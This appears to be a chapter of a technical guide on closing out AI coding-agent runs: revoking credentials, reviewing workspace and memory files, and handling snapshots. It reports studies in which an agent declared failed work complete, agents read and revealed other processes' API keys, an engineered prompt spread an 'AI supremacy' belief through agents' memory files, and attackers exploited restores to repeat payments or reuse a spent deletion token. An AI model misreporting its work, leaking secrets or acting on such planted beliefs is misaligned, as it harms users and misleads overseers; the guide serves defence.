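Ganesan also cites a count by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. Of these, 2,117, or about 9%, were valid and gave access to anyone who found them.

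In their survey of lasting state in agents, Ding and colleagues found that researchers usually treat credentials as configuration to set once, and seldom as state with a lifecycle. They found almost no work on expiring a token when its authority lapses, or on tracing which credential permitted which action.

### Per-run tokens, brokers and rotation

The cleanest arrangement is to give each run its own token, which the harness requests at the start, limits to what the task needs and revokes at the end. No other run depends on the token, and any later use is a sign that something is wrong. *Sovereign Execution Broker* describes an AWS session that may change only the incoming traffic rules of one named firewall group. The session also carries tags that link it to its approval, and a similar tag could hold the run's identifier.

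Sub-agents can have narrower tokens of their own. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a system in which an intermediary issues a new short-lived token each time one agent hands work to another. Each token works only for the agent that receives it, and revoking a token also revokes any derived from it.

The IETF's security guidance for OAuth recommends binding tokens to a separate private key, so that a stolen token works only if the sender proves possession of the key. It also recommends tokens that only one service accepts. Key binding fails if the thief gets the key too, which could happen if someone saves a snapshot of a sandbox with both in memory. Ganesan proposes keeping such keys in secure hardware and giving cloud agents credentials that last for a single task, but has not built a full version.

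Many services can't issue per-run tokens and offer only a static key. For these, a broker can hold the key outside the sandbox and add it to each request, as a session proxy does with logins. The agent only names the connection to use. When the run ends, the operator withdraws that run's access to the broker. Other runs can keep using the same key because the finished run never had a copy.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker sold by Corvic, their employer. They searched the sandbox's environment variables and 12 common file locations for credentials and found none. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code making it contained no key. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and the responses showed that the broker had not sent the key there. The broker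 passed all 16 security checks.

A second connection, to an economic data service, failed because the broker placed the key in a request header, while the service expected it in the web address. The failure exposed nothing, but it shows that each connection needs its own test. The evaluation was small and did not cover redirects, token renewal or attacks on the broker itself.

A broker also does little about excessive permissions. The researchers lowered their score for that risk only from 20 to 15 on their own 25-point priority scale, because an agent without the key can still ask the broker to delete something. The agent might also ask a service to create a new key and receive it in the reply. Brokered connections therefore need narrow permissions, and the search for newly created keys is still necessary.

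Rotation, replacing a shared key on a schedule, requires the least change of the three but is also the weakest. If an operator replaces a key every 30 days, the copy left by a run that ends at a random time keeps working for another 15 days on average. At 1,000 runs a day, about 30,000 runs will use the same key before the operator replaces it, and the service's log may not show which of them made a given request.

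Per-run tokens are the best choice where the service supports them, and a broker suits services that accept only a static key. The broker's own keys still need to be rotated. Rotating other shared keys is a temporary measure until per-run tokens or a broker is in place.

### Long runs and shared keys

Operators often give agents long-lived tokens because they fear that a short-lived one will expire mid-task. Refresh tokens address this and, according to the IETF's guidance, let a server issue access tokens with short lifetimes and reduced permissions. A six-hour run could use 24 successive 15-minute tokens without asking the user to log in again. For AWS roles, the harness can request a new session before the old one expires.

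The component that renews the tokens should run outside the sandbox, so that the agent receives only the current access token. When the run ends, the harness stops the renewals and revokes the refresh token. Any access token that the agent copied then expires within 15 minutes, even if the service never checks for revocations.

This arrangement makes the run dependent on the authorization server, so an outage there could interrupt the work. The harness should renew tokens a few minutes early and retry a request that fails because its token has expired, if repeating the request is safe. Long-lived tokens also need such handling, because the OAuth revocation standard requires programs to be ready for a token to become invalid at any time.

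The objection to revoking shared keys is harder to answer, because revocation stops everyone who uses them. Zhu and Wang describe a worker program that serves two customers under separate authorizations. When one customer withdraws, shutting down the worker would interrupt the other's work, but leaving it running could let it continue the first customer's tasks under the second's authority. In their solution, the worker can continue only after it explicitly switches to the remaining authorization, and the system blocks any action that still relies on the old one.

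With an ordinary API key, the nearest equivalent is a replacement in stages:

1. Create a second key at the service.
2. Move every other program and run to the new key. The finished run does not get it.
3. Watch the service's log, if it has one, until nobody uses the old key. A program that runs once a month can be easy to miss.
4. Delete the old key and confirm that the service refuses it.

The finished run's copy of the key keeps working until the fourth step, so the overlap needs a deadline. If somebody has stolen the key, it is usually better to revoke it immediately and accept the interruption. Moving each program to its own key, instead of one new shared key, makes the second step longer, but nobody has to repeat the procedure after the next run.

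## Deciding which workspace files to keep

Once the run's credentials are revoked, the next decision is what to do with the workspace files. Deleting too many may destroy the only copy of useful work, but leftover files can mislead the next agent that starts in that workspace. A workable rule is to keep only files that somebody can name a use for, and to store them outside the old workspace.

### Sorting the files by purpose

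A file's purpose is a better guide than its type or age.

| Kind of file | Example from the bug-fixing run | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverables | The corrected source file and its new test | Export, then delete the working copy | The workspace may hold the only copy |
| Copies of input data | A sample of customer records with faulty dates | Delete, but record the source and a hash | The original exists elsewhere, and the copy may contain personal data |
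| Downloaded content | A web page about date formats | Delete, but record the address and time | Outsiders wrote it, and it may contain instructions aimed at agents |
| Build products and caches | Installed packages and compiled files | Delete, unless rebuilding is slow and the cache predates the agent's work | Anyone can rebuild them, and the agent may have altered them |
| Notes and memory files | A note that the date tests "fail at random" | Keep only what a person has confirmed | Later agents may treat a guess as fact |
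| Instruction and configuration files | Project instructions and tool settings | Restore the starting version unless a person approves the change | Later runs load them automatically |

Before deleting input data, someone should check that the original still exists, because an export from a live database may be impossible to repeat. A downloaded web page is worth keeping if the result depends on it and the site could change.

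Deliverables can also be easy to miss. By default, the version control system Git doesn't show files in its status listing if the project tells it to ignore them, and these often include local databases and generated reports. Commits that the agent never pushed exist only in the workspace's hidden ".git" directory. In a Cursor forum post, *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint*, a user describes a wipe of project data that neither undelete tools nor the system's saved copies could reverse. One component survived because it had an external repository and a backup outside the workspace.

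A harness can do much of this sorting automatically. TanStack's *What a Snapshot Stores* lists what its libraries leave out by default when they save a workspace's files, including installed JavaScript packages, the ".git" directory, files whose names begin with ".env", two instruction files called CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, and several folders of agent skills. These defaults are a sensible starting point, but they would discard unpushed commits and a harmless ".env.example" file that belongs to the project. An executable script stops the whole save unless a rule excludes it, so a script that is a deliverable has to be saved another way.

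Caches are the main files worth keeping even though anyone could rebuild them. TanStack's *Lifecycle & Snapshots* describes cloning the repository and installing packages as the resource-intensive part of a run, and suggests saving the sandbox right after setup. That copy is also safer than one made at the end of the run, because the agent has not yet acted.

### What an unfinished attempt does to the next agent

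Half-finished code is tempting to keep because it looks like a head start. *SWE-Residual*, published in October 2026, tested whether it is one. Three inexpensive models first attempted tasks from two benchmarks. In DeepSWE, an agent changes a code repository, while in Terminal-Bench it works on a whole machine, including installed software and running processes. Both benchmarks grade the agent with tests it never sees.

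The researchers kept only attempts in which the agent made real changes and declared the task complete but failed the hidden tests. Two people then checked that each was a coherent attempt at the task. This produced 198 end states from 111 tasks.

Five frontier agents then worked on the same tasks from a clean start and from these inherited states. The request, hidden tests, harness and budget were the same in both conditions, and nobody told the agents that an earlier attempt existed. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

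| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 38.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 71.4 | 36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 42.9 | 20.6 |

Success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench range is less precise because it comes from 21 tasks, so each task counts for almost five points. The inherited work was often close to correct, and the median DeepSWE state passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, yet agents did better when they wrote everything themselves.

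The proposed cause is acceptance bias, in which an agent that finds earlier work uses it to decide what remains to be done and doesn't check it against the original request. On DeepSWE, 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed continuations ended with the same tests failing as at the start. The agents could pass most of the tests that the inherited state failed. They passed 72.8% to 88.4% of them from a clean start, but 14.4% to 47.7% when they continued from that state.

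Every agent that continued earlier work inspected the inherited changes and could have discarded them and started again, but none did. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the model passed when it started clean. It read the changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted after 43 steps without editing a file. In its closing message, it reported that it had implemented the package.

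In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it, while three of the other agents did so at most twice each in samples of the same size. GPT-6-Sol still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, so failing to recognize bad work was only part of the problem.

Changes from a failed or unverified attempt should go on a separate branch, and the next run should start from the original commit.

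### When leftovers help

The experiment didn't test correct leftovers, because every inherited state in it had failed. It also didn't test well-documented ones. The DeepSWE changes were uncommitted, with no history to explain them, and the agents received no handover note or warning. The experiment also didn't include a later run with a different task in the same workspace, which may be more common in practice.

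In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) studied workspace files left behind with documentation. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks, froze the repository and had another agent take over. The successor received the repository either alone or with one of three additions: a full log of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields. They repeated this with three successor models.

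Each of the three additions reduced the successor's work, lowering the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59%, depending on the model and the kind of record. At 61 of the 181 points, the repository already contained a correct solution. Successors preserved it in 77% to 95% of runs without a record and in 92% to 98% of runs with one.

Records helped less with unfinished work. Successors that had only the repository completed 14% to 24% of those tasks, and the best kind of record for each model raised this to between 24% and 28%. One model did slightly worse with either kind of notes. KC and Budathoki also told every successor that the existing work might be wrong and that the original request took precedence, which may have limited acceptance bias. They compared documented leftovers with undocumented ones, not with a fresh start, so their results don't show that continuing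 is better than beginning again.

Evidence for keeping files also comes from 45 real sessions that Khan and K S collected from one developer. Across 24 pairs of sessions, they found 292 cases where one session wrote a file and the other later read it. Only 4.5% of the later reads came within ten minutes of the last write, and the median gap was 8.8 days. Deleting every file as soon as its session ended would have destroyed any of these files that had no other copy, and a one-week delay would still have been too short in more than half of the cases.

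Besides covering only one developer, the study matched files by path, so their content could have changed between sessions, and a read doesn't prove that the later session needed the file. But the figures do show that a lack of immediate reuse is poor evidence that a file is useless. Exporting finished work to version control keeps it available for as long as anyone wants it, without preserving the scratch files and guesses around it.

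### How notes become instructions

Agents write notes so that a later session can continue without repeating the investigation. Suppose the bug-fixing agent sees a date test fail once and pass on the next attempt, and writes in the project's memory file that the date tests fail at random and can be ignored. When the next session starts, the harness looks for memory files by name and adds their text to the model's input. The model receives the guess alongside the developer's instructions, often with nothing to show that an agent wrote it.

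Li and colleagues confirmed that in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, text that an agent wrote to a project or user memory file appeared in the model's input at the next session. Notes in the user-level file appeared in every project, so a note about one repository can affect unrelated work.

Settings files carry a similar risk. In bypass mode, all three agents could write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in the mode that automatically approves edits. The researchers did not show that the programs then adopted the changes.

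Loading a note does not guarantee that the agent will act on it. When Li and colleagues put a false date in a note, the agents did not act on it in any of 30 runs, because they checked the date with a system command. A claim that can't be checked with one command, such as the remark about random test failures, may be harder for an agent to correct.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how such text can spread between agents. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a prompt that promoted a belief and urged the agent to spread it. That agent could only send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief by the end. Harmful beliefs spread less readily than benign ones, but a belief in AI supremacy still infected agents running on some models, including Gemini 3 Flash, though not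 Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In a second set-up, where agents lost their context between short meetings, beliefs persisted through the files the agents had written.

The researchers had refined the prompts over many generations to make them spread, so the results do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection and is easy to add when reviewing the files.

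The reviewer should treat a changed memory or instruction file like a code change, comparing it with the version from the start of the run. For each new line, the reviewer asks whether it is true, whether somebody has checked it, and whether every future run in that project needs it. A fact about this task alone belongs in the handover statement, which later runs do not load automatically.

### Copies that survive deletion

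Deleting a file from the workspace removes only that copy. When Li and colleagues deleted a memory file, its text remained in the session transcript. Fetched web pages also remained in the transcript after the task in all 15 real-model runs, five for each program. Their first web-page test wrongly found nothing left behind because two of the agents had used a tool that refused to fetch the page. A search for leftover content is meaningful only if the content was present during the run.

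Anthropic warns that if a Claude Code tool reads a ".env" file, any secrets in it go into the session log, which is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. The log is outside the project directory, so deleting the project doesn't delete it. tsukuboshi reports in *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code* that the program deletes this history after 30 days by default. Some other files, including the memory of sub-agents, stay until the user removes them. Kimi Code CLI, another coding agent, also keeps session history, logs and login credentials in a folder under the user's home directory, according to Kimi's *Data locations*.

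Copies can also exist in forms that a search by file name will miss. Li and colleagues list summaries and embeddings, numerical representations of text that agents use to search their notes. They found no mechanism that tracks these copies when the original disappears. TanStack's *Portable Sandbox Snapshots* describes storage in which identical files share one saved copy, and unused copies remain until somebody deletes them. Disk images and backups may also contain the same files.

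None of this matters for an ordinary scratch file. If a file contains customer data, the person closing the run should search the exported transcript for the file's name and some of its distinctive content, then record which copies remain and who controls them. Editing the transcript to remove the data would damage the audit record unless the edit follows the redaction procedure described earlier.

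### A practical handover

The handover takes place after the agent has stopped and before anyone deletes the sandbox.

1. Compare the workspace with the commit the run started from. Include ignored files and unpushed commits.
2. Export the named deliverables to version control, or to company storage if they are not code. Open them from the new location to confirm that they are complete.
3. Review changes to memory, instruction and configuration files. Restore the starting version of anything that nobody approves.
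4. Attach a statement of what the run verified.
5. Delete the rest.

NVIDIA's *Backup and Restore Workspace Files* explains that the built-in save command for the company's NemoClaw sandboxes omits files that hold credentials. Users who rely on certain memory files have to check that the command in their release saves them, or copy them by hand before destroying the sandbox. Copying everything is unsafe because one of the agent's state folders can contain login secrets.

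The statement should make it possible to continue the work without trusting the agent's opinion of it. KC and Budathoki's fixed-field notes are a useful model because the harness fills in the facts it can observe and the agent supplies only the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar record that includes the starting and final revisions, the commands run and the tests observed. For the bug fix, a combined version might look like this:

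| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | The commit the run started from and the commit it pushed | Harness |
| Changed files | The date parser and one test file | Harness |
| Last check | Full test suite, run after the final edit, all tests passed | Harness, from the exit code |
| Failed attempts | A first fix broke dates without a time zone | Agent |
| Not checked | Dates with two-digit years | Agent, with the developer's review |
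| How to undo it | Revert one commit | Agent, with the developer's review |

A general closing summary from the agent is a poor substitute for the full record of the run. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader could learn from agents' routine reports on 37 coding tasks. They had a language model answer 4,799 questions about matters such as failures, decisions and remaining risks. It scored 92.7% with the full record but only 52.0% with the reports. At the end of 30 tasks that the agents had fixed correctly, the gap was still 34.8 points.

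The most common problem was that the report mentioned a fact without enough detail. In one case, an agent had created two test scripts, but the report referred only to a test, without naming the scripts or explaining what each did. Someone deciding which files to delete would need those details. Merely mentioning missing facts in reports made no measurable difference to their scores, but adding the evidence behind those facts raised scores by about 19 points. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence, so an ordinary report writer would probably gain less. Even so, including the test command, its result and the revision it ran on makes a handover much more useful than writing only "tests passed".

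### Why the agent should not choose what to delete

Asking the stopped agent to tidy up would start a new run and let the agent decide which files to keep when its own work is in question. The inherited states in *SWE-Residual* all came from agents that had declared failed work complete. An agent with the same mistaken belief could delete the failing test output as clutter and keep the faulty code.

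Research on code removal gives some idea of how well agents choose what to keep. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) compared the logging statements removed by agents and by developers in the same projects. Depending on the agent and model, the agents targeted only 51.8% to 65.8% of the developers' removals, and they often removed other statements as well. They did best when removing logging infrastructure, matching 76.6% of the developers' removals. When replacing one kind of logging with another, they matched 30.9%, and 55.0% of the removals they made were ones the developers had not made.

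*RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark of 200 tasks in which agents must remove obsolete code from Python projects without breaking them, also found gaps in this ability across seven models. Both works cover code within a project rather than whole workspace files, and a developer's choice is not always the only right one. But wrong deletions can be harder to undo in a workspace, since a file that was never under version control may be lost permanently, while a line deleted from a repository is easy to restore.

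A harness can follow a fixed rule without guessing what a file is for. The simplest rule is a list of paths written before the run starts. When the run ends, the harness exports those paths and destroys the whole sandbox. TanStack's *Pick Which Files to Keep* gives an example that stores only the source folder, although the agent can write anywhere in the workspace. In TanStack's libraries, a custom list of exclusions replaces the default one. An operator who adds a rule to skip large data files without copying the defaults could therefore start saving ".env" files, although the libraries still blank out the secret values they recognize.

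On a developer's own machine, the harness cannot delete everything, so it should record which files exist before the run and automatically delete only files that appeared during it. A person should still review the list of new files, because the developer may have created some of them while the agent was working.

The agent can still help by listing its deliverables in its last message, so the harness can compare the list with the actual changes. If the list doesn't match the changes, or a file fits no rule, the safe response is to stop and ask. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an orchestration system that had given several agents the wrong starting revision. After the repair, the system let workspaces on the expected revision proceed, but it stopped with a visible error on any workspace containing work it could not safely move.

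## Keeping, restoring and deleting snapshots

Deleting a file from the workspace does not remove it from earlier snapshots, which are saved copies of the whole machine. A snapshot may still contain every file a reviewer has just rejected, and some snapshots can also restart the agent's old processes. Most finished runs don't need a snapshot, because the exported files and a fresh sandbox are enough to continue the work.

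### What each kind of saved state contains

Vendors use "checkpoint" and "snapshot" loosely for three kinds of saved state.

| Saved state | What it contains | What a restore does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation checkpoint | Messages, tool results and progress, and in some products the edited files | The agent continues from an earlier point in the conversation | Running processes and most of the disk |
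| Disk snapshot | The files on the sandbox's own disk, including installed packages and local schedules | The machine boots from the saved disk | Memory and running processes |
| Disk and memory snapshot | The disk, running processes and everything the processes had loaded | The processes continue from the moment of the copy | Connections to other machines, which usually drop |

None of the three contains the state of outside services. Guo and colleagues add that restoring workspace files does not restore the processes that were using them, so a rewound coding agent may find its old files but no running test server.

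Saving memory makes a restart much faster. On CodeSandbox, which hosts development environments, a sandbox starts in 1 to 2 seconds from memory, 5 to 20 seconds from disk and 20 to 60 seconds from its archive, according to the company's *Persistence* documentation. E2B takes about four seconds per GiB of memory to pause a sandbox but about one second to resume it.

*Snapshots*, by the cloud computing company Modal, warns that even a memory snapshot, the fullest kind of copy, does not properly restore background processes started by a command. Modal's disk snapshots also leave out mounted volumes, which are separate storage attached to the sandbox, so deleting a snapshot does not delete the data on those volumes.

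### Secrets, processes and random numbers in memory

A program has to decrypt a secret before it can use it. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's GitHub token is in an encrypted vault, and a program in the sandbox fetches it to push the branch. While the program holds the token, the token is in memory in readable form. E2B's full snapshots save all in-memory state, so one taken at that moment would copy the token, even though a search of the disk would not find it.

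Such a secret can be easy to extract from a running machine. Li and colleagues found that under all three command-line agents they tested, one process could read another's environment variables, including API keys, if both ran as the same user. They also asked a real model to read a secret this way, five times in each program. Codex CLI's agent revealed it all five times and Claude Code's four times, while Gemini CLI's always masked it. They tested live containers, but a process restored from a memory snapshot has the same environment variables as before.

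Encrypting a snapshot protects it in storage. Modal, for example, lets customers encrypt directory snapshots with keys they hold. But a sandbox started from an encrypted snapshot still has the secrets in readable form, so encryption does not make it safe to restore old credentials.

Restoring a memory snapshot can also restart processes that someone had stopped. If someone takes a snapshot while a script is retrying a request in a loop, then kills the sandbox, the loop ends, but restoring the snapshot starts it again. The dropped connections offer little protection, since many programs reconnect automatically.

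Two machines started from the same memory snapshot may produce the same random numbers, because most programs compute them from an internal state held in memory. The machines could then choose identical session IDs or encryption keys. Some virtual machine hosts signal a restore so that the operating system can add fresh randomness, but a generator inside an application may not react to the signal. Restarting after the restore is safer for any application that creates keys.

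Snapshot tools commonly allow several machines to be started from one copy. E2B lets customers start many sandboxes from a single snapshot while the original keeps running. *Snapshots*, from Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for running agents on Kubernetes clusters, describes preparing one sandbox, capturing its disk and memory, and starting a pool of sandboxes from the result. If the prepared sandbox held a token, every sandbox in the pool holds the same one. The service that accepts the token may be unable to tell the sandboxes apart, and revoking the token cuts them all off.

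Restoring a snapshot on several machines also duplicates unfinished work. If a process was about to post a comment when the snapshot was taken, ten restored machines could each post it. A shared snapshot should therefore come from a machine that has finished its setup but has not yet received credentials or a task. With Agent Sandbox's recommended grouping, a sandbox restores only from its own earlier snapshots, and an operator has to choose a different policy to share them.

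### How long platforms keep copies

A default setting that nobody chose often determines what remains after a run. The table adds official documentation from two more sandbox providers, Daytona's *Persistence* and Vercel's *Snapshots*.

| Platform | Default when a sandbox times out, idles or stops | How long the saved state lasts by default | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Kills the sandbox at its timeout, 5 minutes unless the customer changes it | A paused sandbox stays indefinitely | Undated |
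| Daytona | Stops containers after 15 minutes without activity and pauses virtual machines after 60 | Indefinitely, because automatic deletion is off | July 2026 |
| Vercel | Saves the disk every time a sandbox stops | 30 days after last use | 26 August 2026 |
| Modal | Saves a snapshot only if the customer's code requests one | 30 days after creation for disks and directories, 7 days for memory | Undated |
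| CodeSandbox | Keeps a memory snapshot when a sandbox hibernates | 7 days for memory, 2 weeks for the disk, no set limit for the archive | September 2025 |

By default, E2B destroys a sandbox when it times out, along with any work that exists only there. If the customer chooses pausing instead, the sandbox stays until somebody kills it or a retention period runs out. E2B allows retention periods from one hour to 100 years but applies none by default. E2B still tells customers on another page that no retention setting exists, so it is worth checking what the current interface accepts.

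Platforms also measure a snapshot's age from different points. Codina Segura announced in *Sandboxes now expire based on last use* that Vercel would count from a snapshot's last use instead of its creation. This keeps a snapshot available while people need it, but a forgotten nightly job that starts from the snapshot will also keep it from expiring. On Modal, a new memory snapshot taken from a restored machine inherits the original snapshot's expiry date. If a customer restores a snapshot after four days and then takes a new one, the new one lasts only three more days.

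A setting of 0 has opposite effects on Daytona and Vercel. On Daytona, an automatic deletion interval of 0 deletes a sandbox as soon as it stops, and -1 turns automatic deletion off. On Vercel, a snapshot with an expiration of 0 never expires. Someone who moves a clean-up script from Daytona to Vercel without changing the 0 could keep every snapshot.

Default retention periods also change. Vercel once limited snapshots to seven days and later replaced the limit with a 30-day default. Modal used to keep disk snapshots indefinitely unless the customer set an expiry, so an older account may still hold copies from that time. Setting a retention period for every snapshot avoids depending on these defaults.

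### How paused sandboxes pile up

Suppose an operator runs 200 tasks a day, pauses each sandbox at the end and sets no retention period. Each paused sandbox takes up 5 GB. After 90 days:

`200 sandboxes a day × 90 days = 18,000 sandboxes`

`18,000 sandboxes × 5 GB = 90,000 GB = 90 TB`

The total would level off at 1,400 sandboxes and 7 TB with a seven-day retention period, or at 200 sandboxes and 1 TB with a one-day period.

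The storage figure may be too high for platforms that save only changes. Modal's disk snapshots, for instance, store only the files that differ from the starting image. But there would still be 18,000 sandboxes to account for. If a customer asked to have their data deleted and nobody knew which sandboxes held it, spending a minute opening and checking each one would take 300 hours.

An operator may be slow to notice that paused sandboxes are accumulating, because E2B does not charge for computing while a sandbox is paused and does not count paused sandboxes towards the limit on how many a customer can run at once. The computing bill and the number of running sandboxes would be the same with ten paused sandboxes as with 18,000.

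### Why a restore can repeat a payment

Restoring a snapshot takes the agent back in time, but the bank, the ticket system and everything else outside the sandbox stay as they are. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this can make an agent repeat an action. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob:

1. The framework saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent generates a unique reference and sends the payment with it. The bank transfers $500.
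3. The agent contacts a receipt service, which Bob controls. Bob returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint, so the agent has no memory of the payment.
5. The agent sends $500 again with a new reference. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob now has $1,000.

Banks and other services normally prevent duplicates by ignoring a second request with the same reference. This works when a conventional program repeats its original request exactly, but a language model composes the request again and may write it differently. Zheng and colleagues note that the request can change even at the model's least random setting, because of rounding differences in the graphics processors that run it. Both payments look legitimate in the bank's records, and Bob can crash the agent again to get a third.

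They tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B and connected to simulated services, including a bank that checked for repeated references. The agent duplicated the action after all ten restores and in none of ten runs without one, so the restore caused the duplicates, not a general tendency of the model to repeat itself. The test was small, and by the method Li and colleagues used for their five-run experiments, ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The researchers also placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action, which makes a duplicate much more likely than a checkpoint at an arbitrary time would.

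Their survey of 12 agent frameworks found reports of problems with tool side effects in every one, and found none that guarantees an action will happen exactly once. Some of the reports describe ordinary retries or double calls without a restore, so the survey does not show how common this failure is.

Zheng and colleagues propose a proxy between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the record. If the request has the same purpose as a recorded action, the proxy would return the old response without acting again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the proxy would block the request until somebody explicitly declares a new branch of work. It would also warn the agent before it reuses a spent credential. They have not built or tested this defence, and they acknowledge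 that the second model could misjudge a request or be deliberately deceived.

A simpler precaution for payments is for the harness to assign the reference and store it where a restore won't roll it back. A repeated payment would then carry the original reference, and the bank's existing check would catch it. The reference should be tied to the approved payment, not to the wording of the request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a key derived from the original request may not match after the model generates the request again.

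### How a used approval can come back

Restoring a snapshot can also revive permissions that have already been used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to delete one customer's data under a legitimate request. A manager approves, and the agent receives a token for one deletion. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the token. The agent then has the token but no memory of using it, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data.

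Whether the token can be reused depends on the service that accepts it. If the service checks only the signature, the token still passes and the second deletion goes through, as happened in both trials. When the service kept its own record of used tokens, it rejected every reuse. Two trials are very few, but the result is what we would expect, because a signature contains no information about past use.

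The service's record helps only if nobody restores the service itself to an earlier state. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's database from a snapshot. An operator who restores such a database then needs to cancel outstanding tokens again.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a second safeguard: approvals that name the exact action, including its target, and expire after a single use. The service marks the approval as used in the same step that makes the change. The employee's trick would then fail for two reasons, because the approval names the wrong customer and the service has already marked it as used.

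Santos-Grueiro tested the check with coding agents that were about to publish a bug fix when the owner withdrew permission. A service that verified only the state of the files accepted all twelve unauthorized changes to production, while the service protected by the check accepted none. The tests covered withdrawn approvals but not restored ones, though the same check at the service should stop both.

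### Rolling back remote changes too

Guo and colleagues' *PLANARIAN* (September 2026) tries to roll back remote changes together with the sandbox. Its proxy records how to reverse each database change and refuses any request it can't reverse.

To save a restore point, the system waits for tool calls in progress to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the sandbox, copies the disk and memory, and records the current position in the proxy's list of remote calls. If any step fails, the restore point is invalid. To return to a restore point, the system stops the sandbox, reverses the remote changes made after that point from newest to oldest, and restores the files. It restarts the processes last so that they don't act on a half-restored environment.

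In the *PLANARIAN* design, the agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt and the system tells it that a rollback has taken place, so it can use what it learned and knows that the old effects are gone. The agent in the payment example lost this information.

Saving a restore point after every tool call added only 1% to completion time on nine system administration tasks and less than 3% on 16 software configuration tasks. On 50 tasks that changed a remote database, the overhead was 3%. Making a full copy each time added 20% and 59% in the first two tests. All three tests replayed recorded tool calls, which made the comparison fair but did not measure how agents would behave if they could roll back.

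The low overhead applies only to changes the system can reverse. The prototype handles SQL databases, so it would refuse Bob's payment instead of undoing it. Refusing is safe, but it rules out many tasks people want agents to do. Other systems hold an agent's actions until the agent commits to them. Guo and colleagues note that these systems can cancel an action before its release but not afterwards. Their own method also assumes that nobody else changes the same data during the run. If someone edited a row after the agent did, restoring the old value could erase that person's work.

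Even a perfect restore would not fix many failures. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would follow again. The exact split is uncertain because a language model classified the failures from the records, but the finding weakens the argument for saving every machine in case something goes wrong.

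### What comes back with a resumed session

Restoring an agent can also bring back work that nobody has requested again. When Li and colleagues resumed saved sessions, the content and schedules returned, but the permission mode did not. The scheduled task was in Claude Code, and it did not run in their tests, which used the program without its interactive interface.

The person resuming a session therefore needs to check the list of scheduled tasks, which may include some from the old job. They also need to set the permission mode again, because a run that required approval before every edit may not require it after resuming.

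Restoring a disk snapshot can also restore scheduled jobs. If the bug-fixing run's job for the next morning was on the sandbox's own schedule, starting a new machine from an old disk snapshot brings it back. A job that repeats daily will then run at its next due time.

### When rebuilding from files is enough

The best way to avoid these problems is to rebuild the machine, so that the next run gets only the files somebody chose to keep. This doesn't work for every run. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, set out when a system can destroy a sandbox between two actions and recreate it later:

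- The conversation and the task's progress are stored outside the sandbox.
- Each action starts a new process and doesn't depend on an open shell, a connection or a background server from an earlier action.
- Every file that later actions need is in a designated directory, and the system can recreate everything else from a base image.
- The last action and all its child processes have ended, and the system has recorded their results.

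If a run meets these conditions, the system blocks new actions, exports the designated files and saves a record of how to rebuild the sandbox before destroying it. The system uses fixed checks, without a language model, to determine whether the conditions hold, and it keeps the sandbox if any check or export fails. The same order suits the end of a run, when destroying the sandbox after a failed export might delete the only copy of the work.

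Zhang and colleagues built the system to save memory, not to remove secrets. In one of their traces, a sandbox held about 150 MB of memory while only waiting for the model. They report that every task succeeded in bursts that needed up to 8.6 times the available memory. When they ran one task at a time, keeping the sandbox was faster than rebuilding it because nothing had to restart. With 20 tasks at once, competition for memory erased that advantage.

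A rebuilt machine has none of the old processes or the secrets they held in memory. The exported files can still contain a bad note or a secret, so the file review remains necessary.

The branch from the bug-fixing run is on GitHub, the transcript is in the audit store, and no later task needs the old test server. Before deleting the sandbox, the developer can start a clean one, fetch the branch and run the tests. If they pass, a snapshot from the end of the run isn't worth keeping.

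### Keeping and restoring the exceptions

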